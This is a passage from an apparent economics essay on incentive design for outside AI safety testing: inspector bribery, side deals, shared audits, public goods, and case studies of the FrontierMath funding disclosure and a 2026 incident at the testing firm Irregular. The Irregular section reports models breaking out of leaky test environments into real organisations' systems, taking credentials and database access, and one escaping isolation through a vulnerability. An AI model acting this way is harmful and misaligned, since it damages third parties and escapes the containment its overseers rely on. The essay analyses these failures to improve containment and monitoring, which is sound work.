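For example, suppose two firms search different models, so that one firm's luck is independent of the other's, and each count of findings has a variance of 1. Their costs and dislike of risk are the same as before. A bonus of 0.5 per finding produces an effort of 0.5. If the firms split their bonuses equally, each bears less risk but keeps only half of what its own findings earn, so effort falls to 0.25. To restore the effort, the developer has to double the bonus, and each firm then bears more risk than it did without the deal. If the firms can see each other's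 effort, they can split the bonuses and still insist on an effort of 0.5.

| Arrangement between the firms | Bonus per finding needed for an effort of 0.5 | Cost of risk to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Split the bonuses, effort hidden | 1 | 0.25 |
| Split the bonuses, effort visible | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The developer ends up paying for the risk, because a firm that bears more of it will ask for a higher fixed fee. Itoh showed in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (1993) that, under suitable assumptions, a principal can obtain any given pair of efforts more cheaply when the agents coordinate them.

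Visible effort also makes it easier for firms to enforce an agreement to work slowly, so the developer has to adjust what it pays for. A side arrangement helps the developer when contributors can see one another's effort and their pay rises with what they achieve together. It will probably hurt the developer if they can't see one another's effort or if their pay depends on outdoing each other.

A developer who pays for the total gives up the comparison that corrects for shared luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this trade-off in *Regulating Trade Among Agents* (1990). A later paper, *Collective organizations versus relative performance contracts*, examines the same trade-off and explains that under individual contracts, agents who do not form a group lose their detailed knowledge of one another and can no longer write contracts among themselves.

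In the example of the two firms that search the same model, each firm's count has a variance of 5. The table shows how much of that variance enters a firm's pay under each system when the incentive to work is the same.

| Share of the variance that comes from the model | Developer compares the firms | Firms cooperate and split their pay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3 |

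Comparing firms' results exposes the firms to less risk when more than half of the variance comes from the model. A developer should therefore try to keep firms from cooperating when they search the same model and that model largely determines what they find. It has more to gain from letting firms cooperate when they work on different models or secure different parts of a system.

### Bribing the inspector

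A barrier firm that earns 2 when its barrier passes inspection has good reason to bribe the inspector. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), where a supervisor watches an agent on a principal's behalf. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent would like to suppress, and can hide this evidence but not forge it. The principal can prevent the bribe by outbidding the agent. A contract is *collusion-proof* if

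reward for an honest adverse report ≥ largest bribe the inspected party could offer − cost of hiding the bribe.

The barrier firm would pay up to 2 to suppress proof that its barrier is unsound. If disguising the bribe as a consulting fee costs 0.5, the inspector receives at most 1.5, so a reward of 1.5 for reporting the proof is enough to match the bribe. The reward may cost the developer very little, because a firm that expects an honest report will work carefully. In this example, a careful firm's barrier is always sound, so the inspector never collects the reward.

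However, an inspector who can invent faults and earns 1.5 for failing a barrier could threaten a careful firm with a false report unless the firm pays. The developer should therefore reward only evidence that someone else can verify.

The cost of hiding a bribe is hard to know. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that it depends on the stakes and on how much the colluding parties dislike risk. So if the developer doubles the barrier firm's bonus, it cannot assume that hiding a bribe will still cost 0.5.

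The firm could also pay the inspector beforehand not to inspect at all. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added such bribes and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore these bribes if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Expensive inspections are more vulnerable because an inspector who agrees not to inspect also saves the cost of inspecting. Many tests of advanced models take weeks of skilled work, so they are probably vulnerable to such bribes.

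Tirole's condition also shows a gap in the Illinois audit law. The auditor's pay may not depend on the results, so nobody can use the fee to reward an honest adverse report. But the prospect of future business works like a bribe, and it need not be hidden because renewing a contract is legal. In the earlier example, a critical report costs the auditor an average of four years' profit from that client.

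Random checks could make up the difference. Suppose a second team repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false report. The penalty must then be worth at least 20 years' profit from a client to outweigh the four. Keeping a client in that example is worth ten years' profit, so being barred from the market by the state would be a large enough penalty for an auditor with two such clients, but not for an auditor with only one.

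*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving more discretion to the middle layers of an organisation can prevent collusion between managers and the workers below them. The argument assumes that collusion reduces the organisation's surplus and that the parties have private information. On this view, a developer that scripts every step of an inspection may make collusion easier.

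### Side payments between equals

Rival developers have no principal to deceive, and side payments between them can help. If one developer's carelessness harms another, the second can pay the first to be careful. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties with clear rights and costless bargaining will reach an efficient outcome in this way. But Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that side payments may not lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone has complete information and every promise is binding.

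In the main example, two players can each add one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2 after costs. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 4. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and both get nothing.

Now suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Both contributing is then an equilibrium, which appears to confirm Coase's argument. But the first player can do better by instead offering the second player slightly more than 1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. This raises the cost of the first player's own contribution, so it will certainly not contribute. The second player still will, because the payment just covers what it would lose by contributing alone. The first player gets almost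 3 and the second almost nothing, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie derive a general test for two players. An outcome can last only if it gives each player at least what that player could secure if it alone could make offers. In the example this is 3 each, or 6 in total, but the efficient outcome is worth only 4. With slightly different payoffs, 3 each when both players contribute and 1 each when neither does, the efficient outcome would pass the test. Side payments can also eliminate an efficient equilibrium that existed without them. In another of their examples, an efficient equilibrium that pays each player 2 disappears once the players can make offers, because each could use an offer to get nearly 3.

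Coase's argument holds when only one party's actions affect the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. Likewise, if one developer's weak security endangers a partner that poses no risk in return, the partner can pay for better security. Problems arise when both parties have something to contribute and each tries to shift the burden onto the other.

Efficient agreements are much easier to support with three or more players. A player can commit itself to contribute by promising each of the others a very large sum if it does not. Between two players this promise does not work, because the second can cancel it by promising the same sum back. With three players, one that wanted to cancel the promise would have to pay back both recipients' sums while receiving only its own. Two developers can get the same advantage by adding a third party whose only job is to hold their deposits. Jackson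 and Wilkie warn that this protection weakens if all the players but one can make deals as a group, since together they could cancel the remaining player's promises.

The order of the offers may also matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can keep certain efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers would destroy. This gives rivals some reason to negotiate in rounds, so that each can answer the other's latest proposal. Jackson and Wilkie, whose players make offers simultaneously, argue instead that changing the timing would make little difference to whether efficiency survives.

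Both results assume that a court can see what every player did. Rival developers usually cannot see how carefully the others tested a model, let alone prove it, so their side payments would have to depend on cruder facts, such as whether a developer published its test results.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath contributors

Side arrangements can also affect contributors who do not know about them. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, recruited mathematicians to write problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI models' mathematical ability. OpenAI was paying for the test, which would measure its own models. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but like many safety tests it depended on outside experts who had to trust the organiser.

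*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

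Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't receive permission until OpenAI was about to announce its new model o3 the following month. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Epoch revealed the support on December 20, and OpenAI used FrontierMath to demonstrate what o3 could do.

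Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI acknowledges that its agreement allowed it to tell them, and that it should have done so more systematically. The December announcement also did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them. Epoch explained this only after a contractor who uses the name Meemi complained on LessWrong that many contributors had not been informed.

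The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material, and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians from the start. Neither account contains evidence that OpenAI broke its promise or that Epoch altered a result. But a developer can benefit from private access without training on the problems, such as by using them to choose between model versions. Outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and the mathematicians could not consider any of this when deciding whether to contribute. Some might have refused or asked for conditions.

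The holdout set offers a partial check. If a model does much worse on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI has not seen than on the other 250, something has probably leaked. But the check can detect only large effects. Even if both sets were equally difficult, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would have to score about 13 percentage points lower on the holdout for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Besiroglu described the holdout as a safeguard that Epoch AI had kept, but Epoch AI said it was still finalising the set when it published the terms.

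Epoch kept OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI commissioned further, harder problems. But Epoch changed its approach to disclosure. It promised to give all future contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked. It also began contacting existing contributors individually.

### Disclosing, forbidding or including the deal

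Disclosure works well for arrangements that have a legitimate purpose but change what others think they are agreeing to. Epoch, for example, needed money for a large set of problems, and a mathematician who knows about the sponsor can still choose to contribute. Firms that agree to work slowly will not disclose it, but a rule requiring contractors to report all payments among themselves makes secret deals riskier. In the barrier example, if such a rule raised the cost of hiding a bribe from 0.5 to 1.5, the reward needed to keep the inspector honest would fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

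A developer should forbid payments that can only weaken the main agreement, such as those from an inspected firm to its inspector. It may also want to ban contact between firms whose results it compares. Those firms could then no longer warn each other directly about a faulty test, but they could send warnings through the developer. Where antitrust law allows, rival developers can add a clause that rules out further deals between them. Jackson and Wilkie expect such a clause to help with efficiency.

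When contributors secure different parts of the same system, the developer can write the side deal into the contract. The contract would pay the three firms a total bonus of 3.43 for a safe test, give each the right to inspect the others' work, and set a penalty of 0.86 for carelessness. The accusing firm should not receive the penalty, because it would then profit from a false accusation. It already has a reason to report a careless partner, since a report in time for a repair before the test raises its own chance of earning the bonus from 1/2 to 1.

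## When several developers rely on one contractor

Testing firms often work for several developers at once, and each client negotiates its own fee, deadline and instructions. Economists call this *common agency*, because the clients share one agent. A client has little reason to consider how its terms affect the other clients, and it may rely on them to check the firm.

Deadlines are an example. Suppose an engineer can spend a day either checking the test environment that three clients share or speeding up one client's results. Faster results are worth 1 to that client, but the added risk from the missed day of checking makes each of the three worse off by 0.5. A client that asks for speed therefore gains 0.5 overall, while the three together lose 0.5. If all three ask, each ends up 0.5 worse off than if none had.

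Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, compared separate contracts with one that the clients write together. They found that clients with separate contracts pay as little as possible for the effort they get from the agent, but usually get the wrong amount of it. The main exception is when the agent doesn't mind risk and can afford to pay for any failure. Each client can then make the agent bear that client's whole loss, so the agent will take all the clients' losses into account.

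### Three developers and one hidden flaw

Suppose three developers use the same testing firm, and its test environment has a hidden flaw. An audit of the environment costs 1 and finds the flaw with probability 1/2, independently of any other audit. If no audit finds the flaw, each developer loses 3. The firm shares every finding with all three developers and repairs the flaw for all of them.

| Audits | Chance that the flaw remains | Value the last audit adds for its payer | Value it adds for all three | Audit costs plus expected losses |
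|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 4.125 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 4.56 |

Three audits are best for the group, because the third adds more than it costs and a fourth would not. But once one developer has bought an audit, a second is worth only 0.75 to whoever buys it, less than its price of 1, so in equilibrium exactly one developer pays for an audit. That developer loses 2.5 in total, 1 for the audit and 1.5 from the remaining risk, while the other two lose only the 1.5 each from risk.

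Each developer would therefore like one of the others to pay. If they can't agree on who should, each may hold back in the hope that another will. In the equilibrium where all three follow the same strategy, each pays with a probability of about 0.37, and nobody pays about one time in four.

The result depends on the firm sharing its findings. If it keeps them confidential and repairs the flaw only for the client that paid, each developer will buy one audit. Each of the three audits then protects only one developer, and the total cost is 7.5. The developers are better off with shared findings and a single audit, even though two of them free-ride.

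The numbers also depend on the assumption that the flaw exists. If only one environment in ten had a flaw, each developer's potential loss would have to be 30 to give the same results.

### When the client and the contractor both have to check

A client can also rely on the contractor's own checks. The client and the contractor can each check whether a test environment is really closed, but neither can easily see how carefully the other checked, so effort is hidden on both sides.

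Suppose an open connection would cause damage of 6, and the client and the contractor can each make a check that costs 1 and catches the fault half the time. Both checks are worthwhile, since the first saves 3 on average and the second saves another 1.5. But if the two parties split the damage equally, the first check saves the party that makes it 1.5, and a second check would save the other party only 0.75. That is less than the check costs, so only one of them will check.

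No other split of the damage does better. A second check is worthwhile only to a party that stands to lose at least 4, so the two parties' losses must total at least 8, but the damage is only 6. The other 2 would have to be a penalty paid to someone outside the pair, for the same reason that Holmstrom's teams needed an outside claimant. Cooper and Ross (1985) used a similar argument in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* to explain why warranties rarely cover the buyer's whole loss. Both sides need to bear some of the loss, or the seller will build the product carelessly and the buyer will handle it carelessly.

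Mistaken beliefs can make matters worse. With an equal split, a party will skip its check if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other has made one, so if both are that sure, neither will check.

### Irregular and the open connection

In the summer of 2026, a fault at one testing firm affected four developers. The firm, Irregular, is based in Tel Aviv and tests how well advanced models can hack. In a 2025 press release, Irregular wrote that OpenAI had cited its evaluations and that Anthropic and the British government used its testing framework. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) found Google on Irregular's online customer list, and Meta was also a client. Irregular was valued at $450 million in 2025 but employs only about 35 people, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

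In these tests, a model must find a piece of hidden information in a simulated network. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them, so keeping the network closed is very important. Irregular's network was open to the internet, and some models used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations, generally believing that these were part of the exercise.

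The fullest account of the damage is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs hit the same organisation, and the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

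OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Irregular's network, by contrast, was open from the start. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) counts the Hugging Face breach among Irregular's failures, but OpenAI (2026) treats it as separate from its models' breach of a website during an Irregular test.

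### What each side believed and could have checked

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. It blames this on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but also calls it a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. OpenAI also describes a misconfiguration. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it made internet access available unintentionally, but that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test.

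A misunderstanding and a misconfiguration need different remedies. Writing the setup down would have exposed a disagreement if the two sides had different setups in mind. But if both had the same closed network in mind and someone built it wrongly, their documents would have matched, and only testing the connection would have revealed the fault.

Anthropic lists several checks that would have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have tested every route to the internet before the runs began or watched the logs during the runs. Anthropic or Irregular could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Irregular also ran a background check on the fictional company name it chose, but the check missed a real website with a matching name.

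Testing the connection beforehand would probably have been the easiest check. Only about one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's review involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A connection test can find an open connection even if no model has used it.

Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because its logs are full of attacks the models are supposed to make. The break-ins also tended to come late, often after hundreds of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did much better with a comparable problem. According to OpenAI, UK AISI began a test on July 25 in which it deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them acted outside the test's limits. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. However, UK AISI knew its models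 had internet access, so it had more reason to watch the traffic.

The incidents fit the theory of two-sided hidden effort but don't prove it. Nobody has said publicly that either company skipped a check because it trusted the other to make it. Deadlines are another possible cause. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations, which may leave little time for checking, though the company doesn't blame the deadlines for the fault.

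### Who disclosed what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic later found |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three organisations' systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face breach |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic starts its review, halts its cyber evaluations and finds its three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
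| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents |

The sequence resembles the example with one audit and shared findings. Anthropic did the review, and Irregular warned OpenAI two days after Anthropic contacted it. Globes reports that Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. But Anthropic began its review only because of the Hugging Face breach. The fault had existed since at least April, and none of the four developers is known to have found it before that review.

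Meta and Google spoke publicly only after journalists had found out. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) after The Information had reported it. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed its incidents four months after they happened, following a Wall Street Journal report. In The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, a Google vice president said the company had made sure the three organisations knew and that Gemini had stopped in each case. Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

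A developer that discloses such an incident takes the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to other clients and future victims. Disclosure is also awkward for the contractor, because it depends on clients who may want to keep quiet. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether any clients besides the three known ones had been affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It later said that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, which would mean it already knew about Google when it declined to answer.

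### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its account later in August, saying that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until several weeks later. Irregular's account gave no total number of incidents and described them as one underlying issue that came from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents came from three different scenarios.

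The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects objections from several security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He said the clash of names could have come from a human mistake, an obscure website that was hard to find, or someone registering a matching address after the firm designed the test. Only the last would call for rechecking names continuously, as Irregular proposed. He also said outsiders could not verify anything in the account without dates or the names of the people responsible for the repairs.

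Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought a testing firm should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its services. The Record also criticised Irregular for not saying whether anyone had notified the victims, although Irregular says in its published text that it made sure they were notified.

The contracts between Irregular and its clients are not public, so outsiders can't tell who had to keep the network closed, who had to check it, who would pay for the damage, or whether Irregular had to warn one client about a fault that another had found. None of the companies has answered The Record's questions about legal action or contact with the police over the Irregular incidents, though Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google said it had notified authorities.

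US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) put some of these questions to Meta in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. She asked which standards governed the test's isolation, whether Meta's staff had watched the test live, and who could authorise a test with reduced safeguards. Complete answers would show how much of the checking Meta had kept for itself.

### A joint specification and a named owner

Irregular now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test and agree on them with its clients. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it sets the scope of outside tests, decides on internet access, and agrees on rules for monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Such documents should prevent misunderstandings between a client and the firm, but they won't prevent conflicts between clients if each client has its own document. One client may want internet access for realism while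 another wants a closed network, and a firm that serves both from the same environment has to change the setting correctly every time. A joint specification could keep the network closed by default and require separate approval for each exception.

Developers could base it on existing government guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends limiting network access to a strict list of permitted connections where possible, sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and expecting AI agents to find and exploit configuration errors. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's incidents illustrate why, since its prompts had described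 a closed network that did not exist. One of its models stopped when it realised its target was real, but another continued.

The American agencies also define a *near-miss*, an event that causes no incident but carries a foreseeable risk of one. An open connection would probably count even if no model ever used it. A contract could pay the firm for finding and reporting open connections, which are much easier to recognise than careful work and should turn up more often than break-ins. The reward should go to whoever checks the network, not to whoever builds it, because otherwise the firm could earn more by leaving connections open and then reporting them.

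A specification still has to name the party responsible for each task. The contractor is the natural choice for isolation because it runs the network and can repair it. However, naming only the contractor gives the client another reason not to check. The contract should therefore require the client to run a different check, such as a live monitor that can stop the test. It could also require both sides to sign the result of a connection test before a run starts. A signature makes some of the hidden effort visible to a court, although people may come to sign without looking.

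Clients would have to accept the drawbacks of these rules. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process. This makes the tests safer but less like a real attack. A contractor may also struggle to insist on more time or stricter isolation when a large client objects. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between outside evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to fall back on. A specification that all the clients have signed would make it easier for the contractor to stand by its requirements.

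### Sharing the cost of audits

In the example, the three developers could agree to pay for one audit each and share the results. Each would then spend 1 and face an expected loss of 0.375, for a total of 1.375, compared with equilibrium totals of 2.5 for the single payer and 1.5 for each free rider. But a developer could reduce its total to 0.75 by staying out while the other two each paid for an audit.

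The testing firm can solve this by adding 1 to every client's fee and spending the money on three outside audits. A developer then can't use the environment without contributing. The clients should have a say in choosing the auditors, because an auditor that depends on the testing firm for future work has the same reasons to be lenient as one hired by a polluting plant.

These savings disappear if the firm can keep a fault secret. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI tests, proposes three contract terms that would help prevent this. The firm would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment used and whether that version allowed internet access. It would have to notify every client whose runs used a faulty setup, even if it discovered the fault during another client's test. Clients could also ask the firm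 to check their past runs for a newly discovered fault.

The example assumes that findings are shared. The notice and the right to a check of past runs would make that sharing an obligation. Anthropic had to review its own runs to discover what had happened. With good records, Irregular could have identified all the runs with an open connection, and the other developers would have known at once where to look. The proposal needn't reveal one client's secrets to another, because each client would learn only about its own runs.

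### Who pays for the damage

Liability could in principle produce the right number of audits without any agreement among the developers, as in Bernheim and Whinston's exception. If the testing firm had to pay each developer 3 for an undetected flaw, it would stand to lose 9 and would pay for three audits itself. It would charge the developers 4.125 in total to cover the audits and the remaining risk, or 1.375 each, the same as under the joint plan.

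The firm must be able to pay, though. A limit on its losses also limits the care it takes:

| Most that the firm can lose | Audits it will pay for |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 |
| 8 to 16 | 3 |

After a serious attack, a company of 35 people could not compensate both the victims and several large developers. Insurance would provide the money, but the company would then have less to lose from carelessness unless the insurer inspected its work or raised its premium after a fault.

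Contracts between a developer and a testing firm also leave out the people whose systems a model attacks. In the example, suppose a flaw costs these outsiders another 9. A fourth audit would then be worth 1.125, more than it costs, but neither the firm nor its clients will pay for it unless they expect to have to compensate the outsiders.

The developers can afford larger losses than the contractor, so one of them could promise to cover the contractor's losses in an *indemnity*. A small firm might refuse dangerous work without one. But the promise gives the contractor less reason to be careful, and a promise by the contractor to cover the developer has the same effect on the developer. A conditional indemnity would do less harm. The developer would cover the contractor only if the contractor could show its record of the connection test, and the contractor would cover the developer only if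 the developer could show that it monitored the run. Victims should still be able to claim from either company, so that they don't have to wait while the two argue about whose check failed.

### A second supplier

The Next Web argues that the industry's dependence on one small firm was the real danger. A second supplier would keep one fault from reaching every developer at once, but it would not necessarily reduce the total damage. Suppose the three developers each used a different testing firm, and each firm had its own flaw. Each developer would buy one audit of its supplier, for a total cost of 7.5, the same as with confidential findings. The total was 5.5 with one shared firm because a single audit protected everyone.

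Other suppliers can also make serious mistakes. Models took sustained action against real people during UK AISI's own tests. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it had resumed most of its work. A developer that leaves a firm after an incident may lose the benefit of repairs like these and move to a competitor that hasn't yet discovered its own faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with Irregular.

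The stronger reason to have a second supplier is that it makes the client's threats credible. If a developer has only one testing firm and that firm has to stop, the developer must delay its release or test less thoroughly. It will hesitate to halt a test over a suspicious log entry, and the firm will know this. If another firm can take over within days, the developer is freer to stop the test and investigate.

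## Contributing without a paymaster: public goods among rival developers

A developer that is unhappy with a testing firm can change the firm's fee or hire another one, but it has no such control over a rival. When developers do safety work that benefits all of them, each decides how much to do, and no one can pay or penalise the others. Economists call this the voluntary provision of a public good. They usually predict that contributors will do too little, but the size of the shortfall and the best remedy depend on how the contributors' efforts combine.

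### Three ways efforts combine

Suppose each unit of safety is worth 3 to Developer A, 2 to Developer B and 1 to Developer C, and that an effort of *e* again costs *e*²/2. If total safety is the sum of their efforts, Developer A works until its last unit of effort costs it 3, which happens at an effort of 3. Developer B stops at 2 and Developer C at 1, for a total of 6. But each unit is worth 6 to the three of them together, so the best plan for the group is an effort of 6 from each, for a total of 18. That would raise the total surplus from 29 to 54. However, Developer C's surplus would fall from 5.5 in equilibrium to 0, so it would refuse unless the others compensated it.

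Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two rules under which efforts do not simply add up. Under the *weakest-link* rule, also called a Leontief technology, the lowest effort sets the level for everyone. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares this to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. No developer gains by contributing more than the others, and Developer C will not go above 1 whatever the others do. Any common effort from 0 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, while the best level for the group is 2. The gap between 1 and 2 comes entirely from the differences between the developers. If a unit of safety were worth 2 to each of them, the highest equilibrium would also be 2.

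Under the *best-shot* rule, only the highest effort counts, as when a city has several walls and only the tallest matters. One developer works and the others wait. Developer A working alone at an effort of 3 is an equilibrium, but so is Developer B working alone at 2, because Developer A gains 6 by waiting and only 4.5 by doing the work itself. Developer C working alone is not an equilibrium, because it would stop at 1 and Developer A would do better to step in.

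| How efforts combine | Equilibrium efforts | Equilibrium surplus | Best plan for the group | Surplus under that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 3, 2 and 1 | 29 | 6 each | 54 |
| The lowest counts | The same for all, at most 1 | At most 4.5 | 2 each | 6 |
| The highest counts | 3 by Developer A alone, or 2 by Developer B alone | 13.5 or 10 | 6 by one developer | 18 |

Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and larger under the best-shot rule. He used the first result to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. In the example, the weakest-link rule loses less than addition if the developers settle on the highest equilibrium, but the best-shot rule does not lose more than addition, because costs rise steeply with effort. *An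 Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for the theory under all three rules in a laboratory test where participants moved in turn.

Developers can reach the highest equilibrium more easily if they act in turn and can see what the others have done. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, the first to act can safely choose the highest level that everyone will match, because matching it is then in the others' interest. For this to work, the developers must know one another's costs. According to Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, even the best equilibrium is inefficient when each party knows only its own costs.

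Acting in turn can do harm under the best-shot rule. With only Developers A and B, whichever commits first will do nothing and leave the work to the other. Developer A will then work at 3, but Developer B only at 2. Varian therefore advises that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs should move first.

If a fourth developer that values a unit of safety at only 0.5 entered, it would raise the total from 6 to 6.5 if efforts add up, but lower the highest equilibrium from 1 to 0.5 under the weakest-link rule.

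Government work can displace private work, an effect that *On the private provision of public goods* examines in a general model of voluntary contributions. In the example, this does not happen when efforts add up, because another unit is always worth the same to each developer. Under the best-shot rule, the displacement can be severe. If a public institute supplies a safety level of 1.6 for free, Developer A gains 4.8 by using it and only 4.5 by doing better work itself. All three developers then rely on the institute's work, and the level of safety falls from 3 to 1.6.

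### Which safety work follows which rule

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that jointly developed standards for assessing safety need the combined efforts of many parties. Basic safeguards and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) would be a best-shot good, because others could copy it.

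None of these matches is exact. Once several developers have contributed similar tests to a shared set, another similar one adds little, as with the firms that searched for the same flaw. A standard that few developers adopt may be worth almost nothing, so a standard can be more like a project that needs a minimum number of participants.

The weakest-link rule fits best when careless developers could all do similar damage. A small developer with a weak model may endanger nobody else even if it is careless, while a lapse at a leading developer could cause a disaster. The rule also leaves out that a strong developer can help a weak one. In the example, Developer A could pay Developer C 1 for each unit of effort above 1. Developer C would then be willing to put in 2 units of effort, and so would the others. After paying Developer C, Developer A would gain 3 instead of 2.5.

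The best-shot rule assumes that everyone can tell who will make the best attempt. Nobody knows in advance which research will succeed, so several attempts are usually better than one. A discovery also protects people only where developers use it. One laboratory might be enough to invent a new way of detecting deception in models, but every developer would have to pay to run it. Adoption would therefore follow the weakest-link rule, even though the discovery itself was a best shot.

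### Private benefits, clubs and matching

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups rarely provide a public good just because their members want it. Successful groups offer a *selective incentive*, a benefit that only contributors receive. A group of developers might offer a safety certificate that customers look for, early warnings of new attacks, or a say in drafting standards.

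When efforts add up in the example, each developer should work at 6 but prefers to do less. If the other two work at 6, Developer A would need a private benefit worth 4.5 to do the same, Developer B would need 8 and Developer C 12.5. The largest reward therefore has to go to the developer that cares least about safety. The three benefits are worth 25 in total, which is also how much the extra work adds to the group's surplus. If providing the benefits takes resources worth 25, the whole gain is used up. Selective incentives therefore work best when they take few resources to provide and are valuable to receive, as is probably true of early warnings. If they need money, someone has to raise a fund, and paying into it is itself a public good.

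A group can also restrict the good itself to members. Economists call this a *club good* if one member's use doesn't reduce another's and the club can exclude non-members. Suppose a shared test environment costs 4.5 to build and is worth 3, 2 and 1 to the three developers. No developer would build it alone. As a club, they could finance it with fees of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75, and each would gain by joining.

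No equal fee would raise enough. At 1 each, all three join and pay only 3 in total. At 2 each, Developer C stays out and the other two pay 4 in total. At 3 each, only Developer A joins. The fees must therefore depend on what the environment is worth to each member, and each member has a reason to understate that.

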